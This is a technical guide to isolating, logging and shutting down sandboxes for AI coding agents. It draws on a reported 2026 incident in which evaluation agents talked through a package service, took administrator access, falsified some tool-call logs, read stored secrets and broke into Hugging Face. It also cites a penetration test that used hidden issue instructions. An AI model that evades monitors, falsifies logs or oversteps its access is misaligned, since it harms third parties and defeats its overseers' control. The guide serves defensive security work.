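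In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind. A proxy between the agent and the model holds back a response containing a heavy tool call until the host has capacity to run the call. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. On a machine with 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, the system completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, and the calls took about as long to run. When the researchers scored the same finished programs on a speed benchmark, plain overcommitment changed the scores by 77% on average, compared with 4% for TideSand. An overloaded host could distort a customer's performance tests in the same way.

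The scheduler has to estimate how much a call will need before it starts. TideSand bases its processor estimates on the run's last few calls, and *TenonAgent* (2026) predicts memory use from the content of the call as well as its history. Zheng and colleagues doubt that history is a good guide, because peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks and three runs of one task produced entirely different solutions. TideSand's results suggest that rough estimates are good enough for benchmark tasks, but a hostile customer could mislead the scheduler by making several calls that need few resources and then one that needs many. The example company can avoid the problem by assuming that every shell command needs the full 4 GiB.

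A microVM's guest kernel does not automatically return memory to the host when its programs have finished with it. Huang and colleagues reduced memory use by 21.2% by having the guest find unused memory and report it. An agent that controls the guest kernel can stop this reporting, so the company has to measure each microVM's memory use from outside it and end runs that keep too much. Otherwise, it should plan for fourteen runs per host. DeepSeek also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), confines memory shortages and crashes to one of those machines.

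### Limits on shared services

Limits on the host do not protect the package mirror. Suppose the mirror can answer 400 requests a second. If the company allows each run 50 requests a second and sets no overall limit, forty busy runs can send 2,000, five times what the mirror can handle. If the company sets only an overall limit of 400, one run can use all of it and leave the others waiting.

The mirror therefore needs both limits. When it is busy, it should also serve customers in turn, so that a customer can't get a larger share by starting more jobs. Eight runs at 50 requests a second are enough to use all its capacity. Limits on bytes and stored files also matter, since a single request can fetch a very large package.

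Heavy agent activity caused an outage of OpenAI's package service on 4 July 2026. OpenAI's report mentions no limit on requests, either per run or in total. Per-run limits would have been hard to apply at the service anyway, because many runs shared a credential. Agents were also already administrators of Artifactory, so any limit would have been safer in a separate gateway in front of it.

Responders found the unauthorised administrator access while restoring Artifactory after the outage, so a limit that kept the service running without alerting anyone might have delayed the discovery. A run that keeps hitting a limit should therefore trigger an alert.

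The reviewer can check the limits in a test copy of the environment by starting one run that uses as much of each resource as it can, alongside a second customer's ordinary job. The second job should finish in about the same time as it does on an idle host.

### Ending a run in the right order

When run A finishes or reaches its time limit, the company should take these steps:

1. Stop new work. The control plane marks the run as closed, and the agent program, pull-request tool and credential proxy refuse further requests from it.
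2. End all child processes. Killing only the shell can leave background programs running. In a container, the company can freeze the run's control group and then kill everything in it, including processes that are just starting. The kernel reports when none are left. For a microVM, the host stops the whole machine and keeps its disk.
3. Preserve required evidence. The company copies the logs, the changes to the workspace, and a list of the credentials and outside resources that the run had. The copies go to storage that no run can write to.
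4. Revoke credentials, including tokens that would expire within the hour anyway.
5. Remove external resources. These include unused branches, uploaded files, cloud machines and accounts that the run created.
6. Destroy writable storage. This covers the virtual disk, temporary files, the run's private layer over the package cache, and any snapshots.
7. Verify the result. A separate program checks that the tokens no longer work, the processes and disks are gone, and no outside resource still carries the run's number.

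Ending the processes first stops the agent from changing the evidence while the company copies it. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments for computer-use agents, similarly ends the agent's processes and freezes its files before evaluating them. Revoking credentials before removing resources keeps anyone with a copied token from recreating them. The company deletes the disk late because it may hold the only record of something the run created.

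If the company suspects an attack, it should change this order and revoke the credentials as soon as it has stopped new work, since copying a large disk could take several minutes. It should also freeze the run and copy its memory before ending the processes, because ending them destroys that memory.

A run's stored data can be hard to erase completely. An overcommitted host may move part of a run's memory to a swap file on disk, as TideSand does with runs that are waiting for the model, so a secret that the run never wrote to a file can still end up on the disk. The company can make leftover copies unreadable by encrypting each run's disk with a separate key, and the swap file with a key that changes whenever the host restarts, and then destroying the keys.

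### Crashes and snapshots

A crash can interrupt teardown at any point. If the control plane fails after the fourth step, for example, the tokens no longer work but a cloud machine may run for months. Each step should therefore be safe to repeat, and the control plane should record its progress somewhere that survives a restart. A separate program should regularly compare the list of active runs with the disks, tokens and cloud resources that exist, and remove any that don't belong to an active run. DeepSeek's platform handles part of this by reclaiming a sandbox when its time runs out, even if the program that requested it never closes it.

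Crashed runs also leave unreliable results. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that an interruption can leave half-written state. When a run exceeds its memory limit, the kernel may kill one process and leave the others running, unless the operator has configured it to kill the whole group. The company should rerun the tests in a new sandbox before opening a pull request from a crashed run's workspace.

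A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory, that the company can use to restart the sandbox. It may contain the customer's code and any secret that was in memory when it was taken, so the company has to track and delete it like any other storage. Restoring it can also bring back old state that the company meant to discard. For example, if the sandbox keeps its own count of pull requests, a restored copy could open a second one. The control plane should keep these counts and give every restored copy a new run credential.

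To relieve an overloaded host, TideSand stops a tool call, restores the sandbox from an earlier snapshot (which it calls a checkpoint) and repeats the call later. Restoring the sandbox can undo changes to files and processes, but it can't recall a message or an upload that has already left, so the repeated call might send it twice. Li and colleagues discard each checkpoint when the call finishes, which limits what it can leak. Companies that keep snapshots for faster start-up should take them before any customer's data or credentials enter the sandbox.

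### What outlives the sandbox

Reusing a sandbox saves start-up time but makes the next run depend on how well the company cleaned up after the last one. For short tasks such as compiling code, DeepSeek reuses containers after what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup of task state". That may be reasonable when one organisation runs all the tasks, but the example company would rely on this cleanup to keep one customer's task state out of another's runs.

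*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for agents that operate desktop software. The system stops routing requests to the old session, waits for pending saves and background work to finish, prepares clean files and settings, and sends new work only after checks have passed. According to the paper, separating the files is not enough, because an open document or a delayed request can carry old data into the new session. The example company can avoid most of this work by destroying each microVM after one job. NVIDIA's guidance recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets do not build up in it.

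Destroying a sandbox does not delete copies stored elsewhere. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation recovered signing material that earlier runs had left in a shared cache. Deleting those runs' sandboxes would not have removed it, because the cache belonged to the package service and was meant to outlast individual runs. The company needs to know which run added each item to a cache so that it can find and delete a suspicious run's items. It also needs to replace any secret left in a cache, because it can't be sure who else has copied it.

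An agent's saved memory can leak information in a similar way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent reveals the scientist's unpublished research. In the example system, an agent might save a note about how to build one customer's project and use it in another's. The company should store these notes separately for each customer and delete them when the customer leaves.

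*Ring-0 by Default* found that session transcripts also keep the material an agent fetches, with no expiry date or size limit. The company therefore has to include transcripts when a customer asks it to delete their code, subject to its log retention rules.

Scheduled jobs can act after the rest of a run seems to be gone. A timer inside a microVM disappears with the disk, but it may start again if someone restores a snapshot. A timer in an outside service, such as a nightly CI job or a scheduled cloud task, does not depend on the sandbox and may use that service's own credential. The company should block runs from creating schedules outside the sandbox, or have the control plane record each one and delete it during teardown.

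### Testing for residue

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of what personal agents save between conversations, sets a good standard for testing what remains after a run. Nothing one run produces, including memories, skills and cached files, may be visible to a later run or another worker. The reviewer can test this with two customer accounts and markers that contain no real data.

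| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| A run for A saves a different marker in every place it can write to, including the package cache and the agent's memory; after it ends, a run for B on the same host searches for them | B finds none of the markers |
| A's run starts a background program that contacts a test server every minute | Contact stops when the run ends and does not resume |
| A's run tries to schedule a request for the next day | No request arrives within two days |
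| A's run creates a branch and a small cloud resource | Teardown removes both |
| The reviewer keeps A's run credential and tries it from another sandbox after teardown | Every service refuses it |
| The operators restore a snapshot of A's run after it has opened its pull request | The copy can't use the old credential or open a second pull request |

A search that finds nothing may only mean that the reviewer looked in the wrong place. The reviewer should also plant one marker where B is supposed to see it, such as in a test package on the mirror, and confirm that the search finds it. The reviewer should test parallel runs too, with B searching while A is still active.

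The reviewer should then repeat the tests with runs that end abnormally: let one reach its time limit, make one exceed its memory limit, restart the host during another, and stop the control plane halfway through the teardown of a fourth. The last case is the most likely to leave something behind, because the system may have no record that the teardown is unfinished. After the control plane restarts, the reviewer should measure how long any leftover tokens, disks and cloud resources remain.

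## Would the logs reveal a breach in time to stop it?

Tests for residue show what a run left behind, but the company depends on its logs to know what the run did. Responders need the logs during a run to notice and stop harm, and investigators need them afterwards to work out what happened. Logs that are good enough for an investigation can still arrive too late for a response, so the reviewer should test both uses.

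### The events that make up a run

| Event | Details to record | Recorder | Can the agent falsify it from inside the microVM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts loaded | Digest of each image, package, tool and skill | Control plane, package mirror | No |
| Configuration | Mounts, network rules, limits and versions in force | Control plane | No |
| Identity | Customer, person who requested the job, model, run credential's identifier | Control plane | No |
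| Tool calls | Tool, arguments and result | Service that forwards model calls | Only the results |
| Processes | Program, parent process, start and end | Sensor in the microVM | Yes |
| File changes | Path, and digest before and after | Host, by comparing disks | No, but the comparison covers only the final state |
| Network connections | Destination, time, bytes sent and names looked up | Host's firewall, name resolver | No |
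| Credential use | Credential's identifier, request and reply | Credential proxy | No |
| Policy decisions | Rule version, result and any approver | Pull-request tool, credential proxy | No |
| Teardown | Each step, with its time and result | Control plane | No |

Each "No" assumes that the agent hasn't taken over the recorder as well. Process records are the least reliable, because an agent that controls the guest kernel can change what the sensor reports. They are still useful for tracing ordinary mistakes.

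Some records can also show what did not happen. Hugging Face used its network records to rule out a bulk copy of an internal database that the agents had read, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

The run's number, which already appears in its workload identity and pull request, can link all these entries. Every recorder should attach the number to every entry. The agent should not supply it, because the agent could give another run's number. If each entry also includes the event that caused it, an investigator can trace a suspicious pull request back through the credential use, the policy decision and the tool call.

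*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by matching the agents' logs with its own platform's logs. The two sets of logs had no shared identifier. Hugging Face had the agents' logs only because its responders recovered some of them from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over.

### Getting logs out of the sandbox

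An agent that takes over its microVM can change any log stored there, and a crash may destroy the log. Log entries should therefore leave the microVM within a second or so. For example, METR and Redwood's investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident and found that most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

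The log channel should only let a run add entries of limited size with fixed fields. The run should not be able to read, search, change or delete entries. In the example, a small process on the host can receive each entry, add the run's identifier and the time, and pass it on, so the run needs no network route to the log server. A log server with a general-purpose interface could become another shared service for agents to exploit, like the package mirror.

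The host should also limit how many entries a run can send, count those it drops, and raise an alarm when it drops any. If entries stop arriving altogether, the host should pause the run. This may delay the customer, but it prevents the run from continuing unobserved on a machine it shares with thirty-nine others.

Log text that came from the sandbox is untrusted, even in safe storage. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that Hugging Face's responders had to sort through agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model can help find important entries, but a person should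 read those entries before acting on its conclusions.

### Preventing changes and revealing them

The company can prevent changes to its logs by sending them to storage that accepts new entries but blocks overwriting or deleting old ones until a fixed date. A separate account should control that storage, because an administrator who runs both it and the sandboxes could lift that restriction.

A hash chain reveals changes without preventing them. For each entry, the log server computes

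hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ)

where H is a hash function, eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous value in the chain and "+" means joining the two. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000 entries, every value from h₅₀₀ onwards changes. But a person who controls the log server can recompute them all, so the company should send the latest value to a separate system every minute. An attacker could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without a mismatch.

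The investigators in July had no such protection for one of their main sources. They worked from a copy of the agents' message board made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages but could not rule it out.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published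 their own. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* concludes that operators should keep the record where the agent cannot reach it, which is why most of the recorders in the table above are outside the microVM.

### Missing events and wrong clocks

If each recorder numbers its entries, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. Losing the last few entries leaves no such gap, so the recorder should also send a regular signal that it is working and a final count when the run ends.

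Events that were never recorded leave no gap in the log, but a reviewer can look for them by comparing two independent records. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In the example, the reviewer could pick 100 random connections from the firewall's own record and look for them in the central log. If all 100 are there, probably fewer than 3% of such connections are missing, because with 3% missing, a sample of 100 would be complete only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

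Clock errors can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the host's clock is 90 seconds fast and records a tool call made at 12:00:00 as 12:01:30. If the credential proxy, whose clock is right, uses the token at 12:00:20, that use appears to come 70 seconds before the call that caused it. The company should synchronise its clocks and record how far each has drifted. It should not rely on the microVM's clock, which the agent may control.

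The transcripts OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action happened, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### Secrets, privacy and retention

All logs, like the credential proxy's, should leave out the values of secrets. If the company needs to recognise a leaked secret later, it can store a keyed fingerprint, computed from the secret and a separate key. An ordinary digest is riskier because someone who reads the log could guess short passwords, compute their digests and look for a match.

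Searching logs for stolen secrets can miss most of them. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller analysis recovered. After a breach, the company should replace every credential the run could have used, including those a search misses.

Investigators also have to be careful where they send logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked its log analysis because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

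The example company's logs will contain customers' source code, developers' names and whatever people typed into their requests. The company can store this content separately from the basic facts of each event, such as times, digests and destinations, which are enough for most alerts. Staff should have to give a reason before opening the content, and the company should record each access.

Investigators may need the basic facts for a long time. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. Thirty days of logs would have gone back only to 20 June and missed the agents' first notes and first internet access through the package service in May. Ninety days would have gone back to 21 April and missed by one day the first file that OpenAI knows its agents wrote to that service. The company could reasonably keep the basic facts for a year and the content for thirty days, or longer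 if investigators need it.

It also needs a way to suspend deletion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### The timing test

Logs can help to stop a breach only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to serious harm

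The three periods on the left follow one another. Detection starts when the harmful activity starts and ends when a responder learns of it. The decision period then lasts until the responder orders a stop, and the stopping period lasts until the run can do nothing more. The time to serious harm also starts when the harmful activity starts.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. These targets don't include the time before the activity is flagged. If the monitor flagged it immediately and stopping it took five minutes, the response could take 65 minutes.

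| Harm | Time available | Is 65 minutes fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Example: run A copies a repository to an outside server | 2 minutes | No |
| Hugging Face, 11 July: from the first exposure of a server's secrets to agents sharing credentials | 26 minutes | No |
| OpenAI, 19 July: from the alert to agents reading 956 stored secrets | 160 minutes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 11–12 July: from code running on one worker to high-level access across clusters | Just under 13 hours | Yes |

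The company would need to prevent the two-minute theft, for example with a firewall that blocks the outside server. It could use the log to find out what the agent attempted and, if the theft succeeded, what was lost.

The company can also slow some kinds of harm by limiting upload speed. A coding agent uploads very little in an ordinary job, so a limit of 150 kilobytes a second would rarely inconvenience anyone. At that speed, copying a 600-megabyte repository out of the sandbox would take about 67 minutes. The limit would not protect a private key, which is small enough to upload in a fraction of a second.

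### What OpenAI's alerts revealed

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert reported a scan for open network ports; responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
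| 5 July | An alert followed Artifactory's outage, and responders found signs of administrator access | They took the service offline and removed the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual identity-related requests | Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43; responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and responders correctly identified the source of the alert, so they had the information they needed two weeks before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the decision to let the run continue. Perhaps a port scan seemed normal in an evaluation of hacking skills. Responders should instead compare an alert with what the run is allowed to do, and this run was not supposed to communicate with other runs or move through OpenAI's network.

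The response on 5 July failed for a different reason. Staff recognised a serious compromise, but the people in charge did not know what colleagues had learned about the message board in May and June. Better logs would have helped less than a rule that anyone who sees runs communicating must report it to a named person.

In other cases, nothing examined the data. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning and actions, but says it did not run the software on these evaluations. Some data was probably missing too, since the company is now adding sensors on its hosts and a common monitoring standard across its research environments. A reviewer should record separately whether an event was logged, whether anything examined it, whether someone understood it and whether they told the right people, because each failure needs a different fix.

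On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Pausing them within an hour of the alert would have prevented the theft of the secrets. These times come only from OpenAI, and noze notes that nobody has independently investigated the events.

Hugging Face also had trouble recognising what its systems had detected. noze reports that several security tools raised alerts but that these were given too low a priority. According to SANS, each early probe was too minor on its own to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face credits the eventual discovery to software that connected the signals. In the example, a blocked connection, a rejected credential and a strange request to the mirror might each mean little, but the system should alert someone if all three occur within ten minutes and carry run A's identifier.

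OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, which were outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this behaviour, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on its alarms, and nobody did on 27 June.

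### Who can stop a run?

The on-call engineer should be able to stop any run without asking permission. Restarting it should require someone else's approval, so that the person under pressure to finish the work doesn't decide alone whether restarting is safe. OpenAI now lets paged responders end experiments, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also working on tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

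The example company should automate part of its response to alarms. Suppose it runs 1,000 jobs a day, one job in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful jobs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every eleven days. An engineer who investigates them all will find that about 99% are false, and may stop reading them carefully. Automatically pausing each flagged job would delay only about 1% of jobs.

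The automatic response should at first affect only the run that caused the alarm. If one alarm stopped the whole host, a hostile customer could interrupt thirty-nine other jobs by triggering it deliberately. The host can freeze run A's microVM, cut its network connection and suspend its credentials, then page an engineer. It should stop the other runs only if there are signs that the agent has reached the host or a shared service.

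Planting fake credentials provides a much more reliable alarm than some other methods, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and no legitimate job needs them. SANS recommends this, and OpenAI is adding similar traps.

Shutdown controls must also be out of the agent's reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but the example company should keep such credentials where none of its sandboxes or shared services can read them.

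### Shutdown drills

OpenAI's three alerts all came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sundays 5 and 19 July. The last arrived at 05:03 in San Francisco, where the company is based, though the on-call staff may have been elsewhere. Attackers also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

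The reviewer should therefore hold at least one drill at night or on a weekend, without telling the engineer on call. The company first turns off automatic pausing. A harmless job in a test customer's account then uses a planted credential and sends a request to a test server every second until something stops it. The results might look like this.

| Moment | Time |
|---|---|
| The job uses the planted credential | 02:00:00 |
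| The log server receives the entry | 02:00:02 |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 02:00:20 |
| The engineer answers the page | 02:11:00 |
| The engineer orders a stop | 02:19:00 |
| The last request reaches the test server | 02:21:00 |

In the drill, detection took 11 minutes, the decision to stop the run took 8, and stopping it took 2. Faster log processing would save at most 20 seconds of those 21 minutes. The reviewer should repeat the drill with automatic pausing turned on. If the start of a theft triggers an alarm after 20 seconds of log processing and the pause takes another five, the run stops after 25 seconds, soon enough to interrupt even a two-minute theft.

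The drill should also check that the stop was complete. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the affected family of models, but they later found another version running with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. In the example, the reviewer can start several test runs of the same kind, order the company to stop them all, and compare the control plane's list with the microVMs still running on each host.

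Between drills, the company can check that its alarms still work by regularly sending a harmless test event through them. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes this as a way to catch controls that have failed silently. If the test event doesn't raise the expected alarm within a minute, a separate system should page the engineer and block new runs.

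## How should reviewers test the whole system and reach a verdict?

A working alarm is only one of the things a company needs before it runs a service like the example. The reviewer has to combine the tests of alarms, artifacts, kernels, mounts, networks, credentials, tools and teardown into one decision, and can do so in eight steps:

1. Fix the scope. The reviewer writes down which version of the environment the review covers, who might attack it and which parts the review leaves out.
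2. State each security claim in a form that a test could disprove.
3. Inspect the configuration of the running system as well as its templates.
4. Test the running system with harmless actions that it should block.
5. Trace combined failures by asking what each finding would let an agent do next.
6. Rate the findings.
7. Retest every repair, including other routes to the same harm.
8. Record the remaining risk, who accepts it and when that acceptance expires.

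Results from a review with a different scope may not apply. *AI Code Sandboxes* tested five products, assuming that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machines. It left out attacks between customers, attacks on the control plane and leaks through shared processor hardware. The example company could not conclude from even a perfect result there that it can safely put forty customers on one host.

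The same study gives each test one of five results: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped. It never counts an inconclusive result as a pass. For example, some sandboxes ran programs with the same full set of privileges that the test program had on the host, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the match was a leak or a coincidence. A reviewer who marked such a test as passed would hide the need for a better test.

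### Harmless tests

A harmless test stops as soon as it shows that a limit has failed. The reviewer uses marker files instead of customers' files, dummy credentials that give access to nothing valuable, and outside servers that the reviewer owns. The company should agree in writing to the tests and to the conditions for stopping them, such as a slowdown in other customers' jobs. Tests that could crash a host should run in a separate copy of the environment.

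*AI Code Sandboxes* describes a test that stopped at the right point. In Arrakis, a microVM product, an ordinary program inside the sandbox could open the device that Linux uses to create virtual machines. The researchers sent the device three read-only requests, and each returned real values. They did not create a virtual machine, because they had already shown that a hostile program could reach this part of the kernel.

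A good test also includes a request that should succeed. Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* describes a credential proxy test with three expected results: the key is absent from the sandbox's environment variables, a direct connection to the protected service fails, and a request through the proxy succeeds. Without the last result, reviewers couldn't tell whether the direct connection failed because it was blocked or only because the service was down.

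Testing one setting at a time can miss a gap between two settings. E2B's proxy adds stored secrets to requests for chosen hosts. E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* explains that these rules do not restrict network access, which needs its own allow and deny lists. An operator might miss this and assume that a rule for one host blocks all the others. If the proxy can't find a secret, it still forwards the request without it. A search for leaked secrets would find nothing wrong in either case, so the reviewer should also try to contact a server that has no rule.

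### Why settings and tests can disagree

Reviewers can learn little about a particular installation from the name of the technology it uses. Anthropic's deployment guide rates the isolation of Docker containers as "setup dependent" and that of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent only "with correct setup". In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, so reviewers should test isolation even when the operator says it is in place.

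A reviewer can also misread a setting. In earlier runs for *AI Code Sandboxes*, the researchers checked only the main thread of Arrakis's virtual machine monitor and recorded the system-call filter as missing, but the other 32 threads had it. A check of what Daytona, a container product, reveals about the host's disks passed in one run and failed in the next because the result depended on disk connections left over from earlier activity. The reviewer should therefore repeat important tests on both a fresh host and one that has been busy for days.

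### Tracing a combined failure

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products.

One product resembled the example company's service. When a developer put a special tag on a GitHub issue, agents read the issue and a copy of the repository, proposed a fix and could open a pull request. The testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure. They attacked a separate deployment to protect the live service. One attacker they considered could only read the code and open issues.

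| Defence | What the testers found | Harmless check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's tag counted as consent to every action | An issue could contain instructions that GitHub's normal view did not display | Hide an instruction to print a marker, then see what the developer sees |
| A list of permitted shell commands | Some permitted commands could start other programs | Assume any program can start, and test what the sandbox still blocks |
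| The company's existing cloud infrastructure | The container could connect to an outside server | Connect to a server that the reviewer owns |
| The same infrastructure | The container could access stored copies of other customers' repositories | Put a marker in one test repository and look for it from another's job |
| Existing monitoring | Activity from a trusted internal service raised no alarm | Make a forbidden but harmless connection and wait for the alarm |

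Together, these weaknesses let someone who could only open an issue reach other users' code once a developer applied the tag. Even if the connection to the outside server had been blocked, the attacker could probably have had the assistant post the stolen code in a comment on the issue, where it normally posted its results. Separating the stored repositories would have protected the other users even if every earlier defence had failed.

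The other product let users build chatbots with their own tools. It ran users' Python code by design, so the testers examined what that code could reach. The container had unrestricted outbound access and little system-call filtering, and it held certificates and internal addresses. Its storage kept data from one container to the next, which could expose one user's files to another. When the testers asked for a program that would open a remote connection, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page ran code without involving the model, so a reviewer who tested only through conversation would have missed it.

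The tests can't show how common such faults are, because they covered only two products that one team chose, and the paper does not name the products or count failed attempts. It also reports no retest of the repairs. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code in February 2026 to judge whether agent security had improved since their tests, but examining a different product can't show whether the original two became safer. Results that depended on persuading a model may be out of date, but the open network and shared storage would be just as dangerous with a newer model.

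### What does a comparison with no sandbox show?

In *AgentBay*, Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) compared Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service with an ordinary Linux development environment. AgentBay gives each session its own virtual machine and by default blocks connections that its network policy doesn't permit. In the Linux environment, the agent ran directly on the host with a normal user's privileges.

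In each environment, the researchers tried to delete all files and read the host's environment variables. They also used a malicious web page to try to collect access tokens and send them to an outside server. Both attacks succeeded in the Linux environment. In AgentBay, the deletion affected only the sandbox's own files, the host's secrets did not leak, and the network policy blocked the upload.

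This is reasonable evidence that AgentBay is safer than running an agent with no sandbox, but almost any virtual machine with a firewall should pass the same two tests. Neither attack tried to break out of the virtual machine or send data through an approved service. Alibaba tested its own product and did not report how many times it ran each attack. The paper's list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", without saying which results that covers. A fairer comparison would have used a hardened container with the same network rules. Although the deletion didn't harm the host, a customer whose only copy of a project was in the sandbox would have lost it.

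### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

TechRadar's article scored OpenAI using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, an open project published in March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The agent's code can ignore or bypass the limit | Proxy settings that a program need not use |
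| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock |
| 4 | Hardware enforces the limit, or the protected thing is absent from the sandbox | A microVM, or no network device |

The launch post, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, shows how to combine E2B's sandboxes with Warden, a tool that adds controls on credentials and actions. These are its version 1.0 strength scores:

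| Layer | E2B | Warden | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of actions | Not covered | 2 | 2 |
| Logs | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, counts data theft as "addressed" if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. E2B alone scores 4, 2 and 1, so the guide would rate its protection as partial. Adding Warden raises the credentials score to 2, so the combination meets the threshold.

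These scores may already be out of date. E2B scored 1 for credentials because secrets were in environment variables that the agent could read. According to its documentation, E2B can now store secrets and have a proxy add them to requests outside the sandbox. The guide gives an external credential proxy a 4, so E2B might meet the threshold without Warden if the operator uses this feature instead of putting tokens in environment variables. Contributors can change scores through the project's repository, so a reviewer should check the current scores and thresholds there.

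Meeting the threshold also doesn't make theft impossible. TechRadar's article gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, and agents got through it.

### When is the higher score justified?

Taking the higher score at each layer assumes that both products control the same actions. Suppose an operator combines E2B and Warden, as in the launch post. Warden protects the key for the model service, but the operator also puts a Git token in an environment variable.

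| Secret | E2B | Warden | Higher score for this secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the model service | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Git token | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker can choose the easier target, so the credentials layer deserves a 1 and the combination misses the threshold. A safer rule is to find the highest score among the products that control each action, and then use the lowest of those results for the layer:

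layer score = lowest, over all actions, of the highest score among the products that control that action

Even this rule can be too generous, because it assumes neither product opens a path around the other. If the operator adds a destination to the sandbox's allowlist so that the second product can send its logs, the agent may be able to use that destination too. The combination could then be weaker than the first product alone. If the second product runs inside the microVM, an agent with full control of the guest kernel may be able to turn it off, and its limits would deserve a 1.

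To test the rule, the reviewer can list every way the agent can read a file, use a secret or contact a server, then try a forbidden version of each with both products running. Repeating the tests with each product turned off in turn shows which one enforces each limit and helps find failures with a common cause.

### How good is the evidence behind the scores?

TechRadar's article reports that nearly all the project's scores are inferred from documentation, not from testing the products. The guide calls such scores preliminary and warns against treating them as a security audit. It also scores features that are off by default as if the operator had turned them on, and flags the difference. A product's published score can therefore be higher than that of a typical installation.

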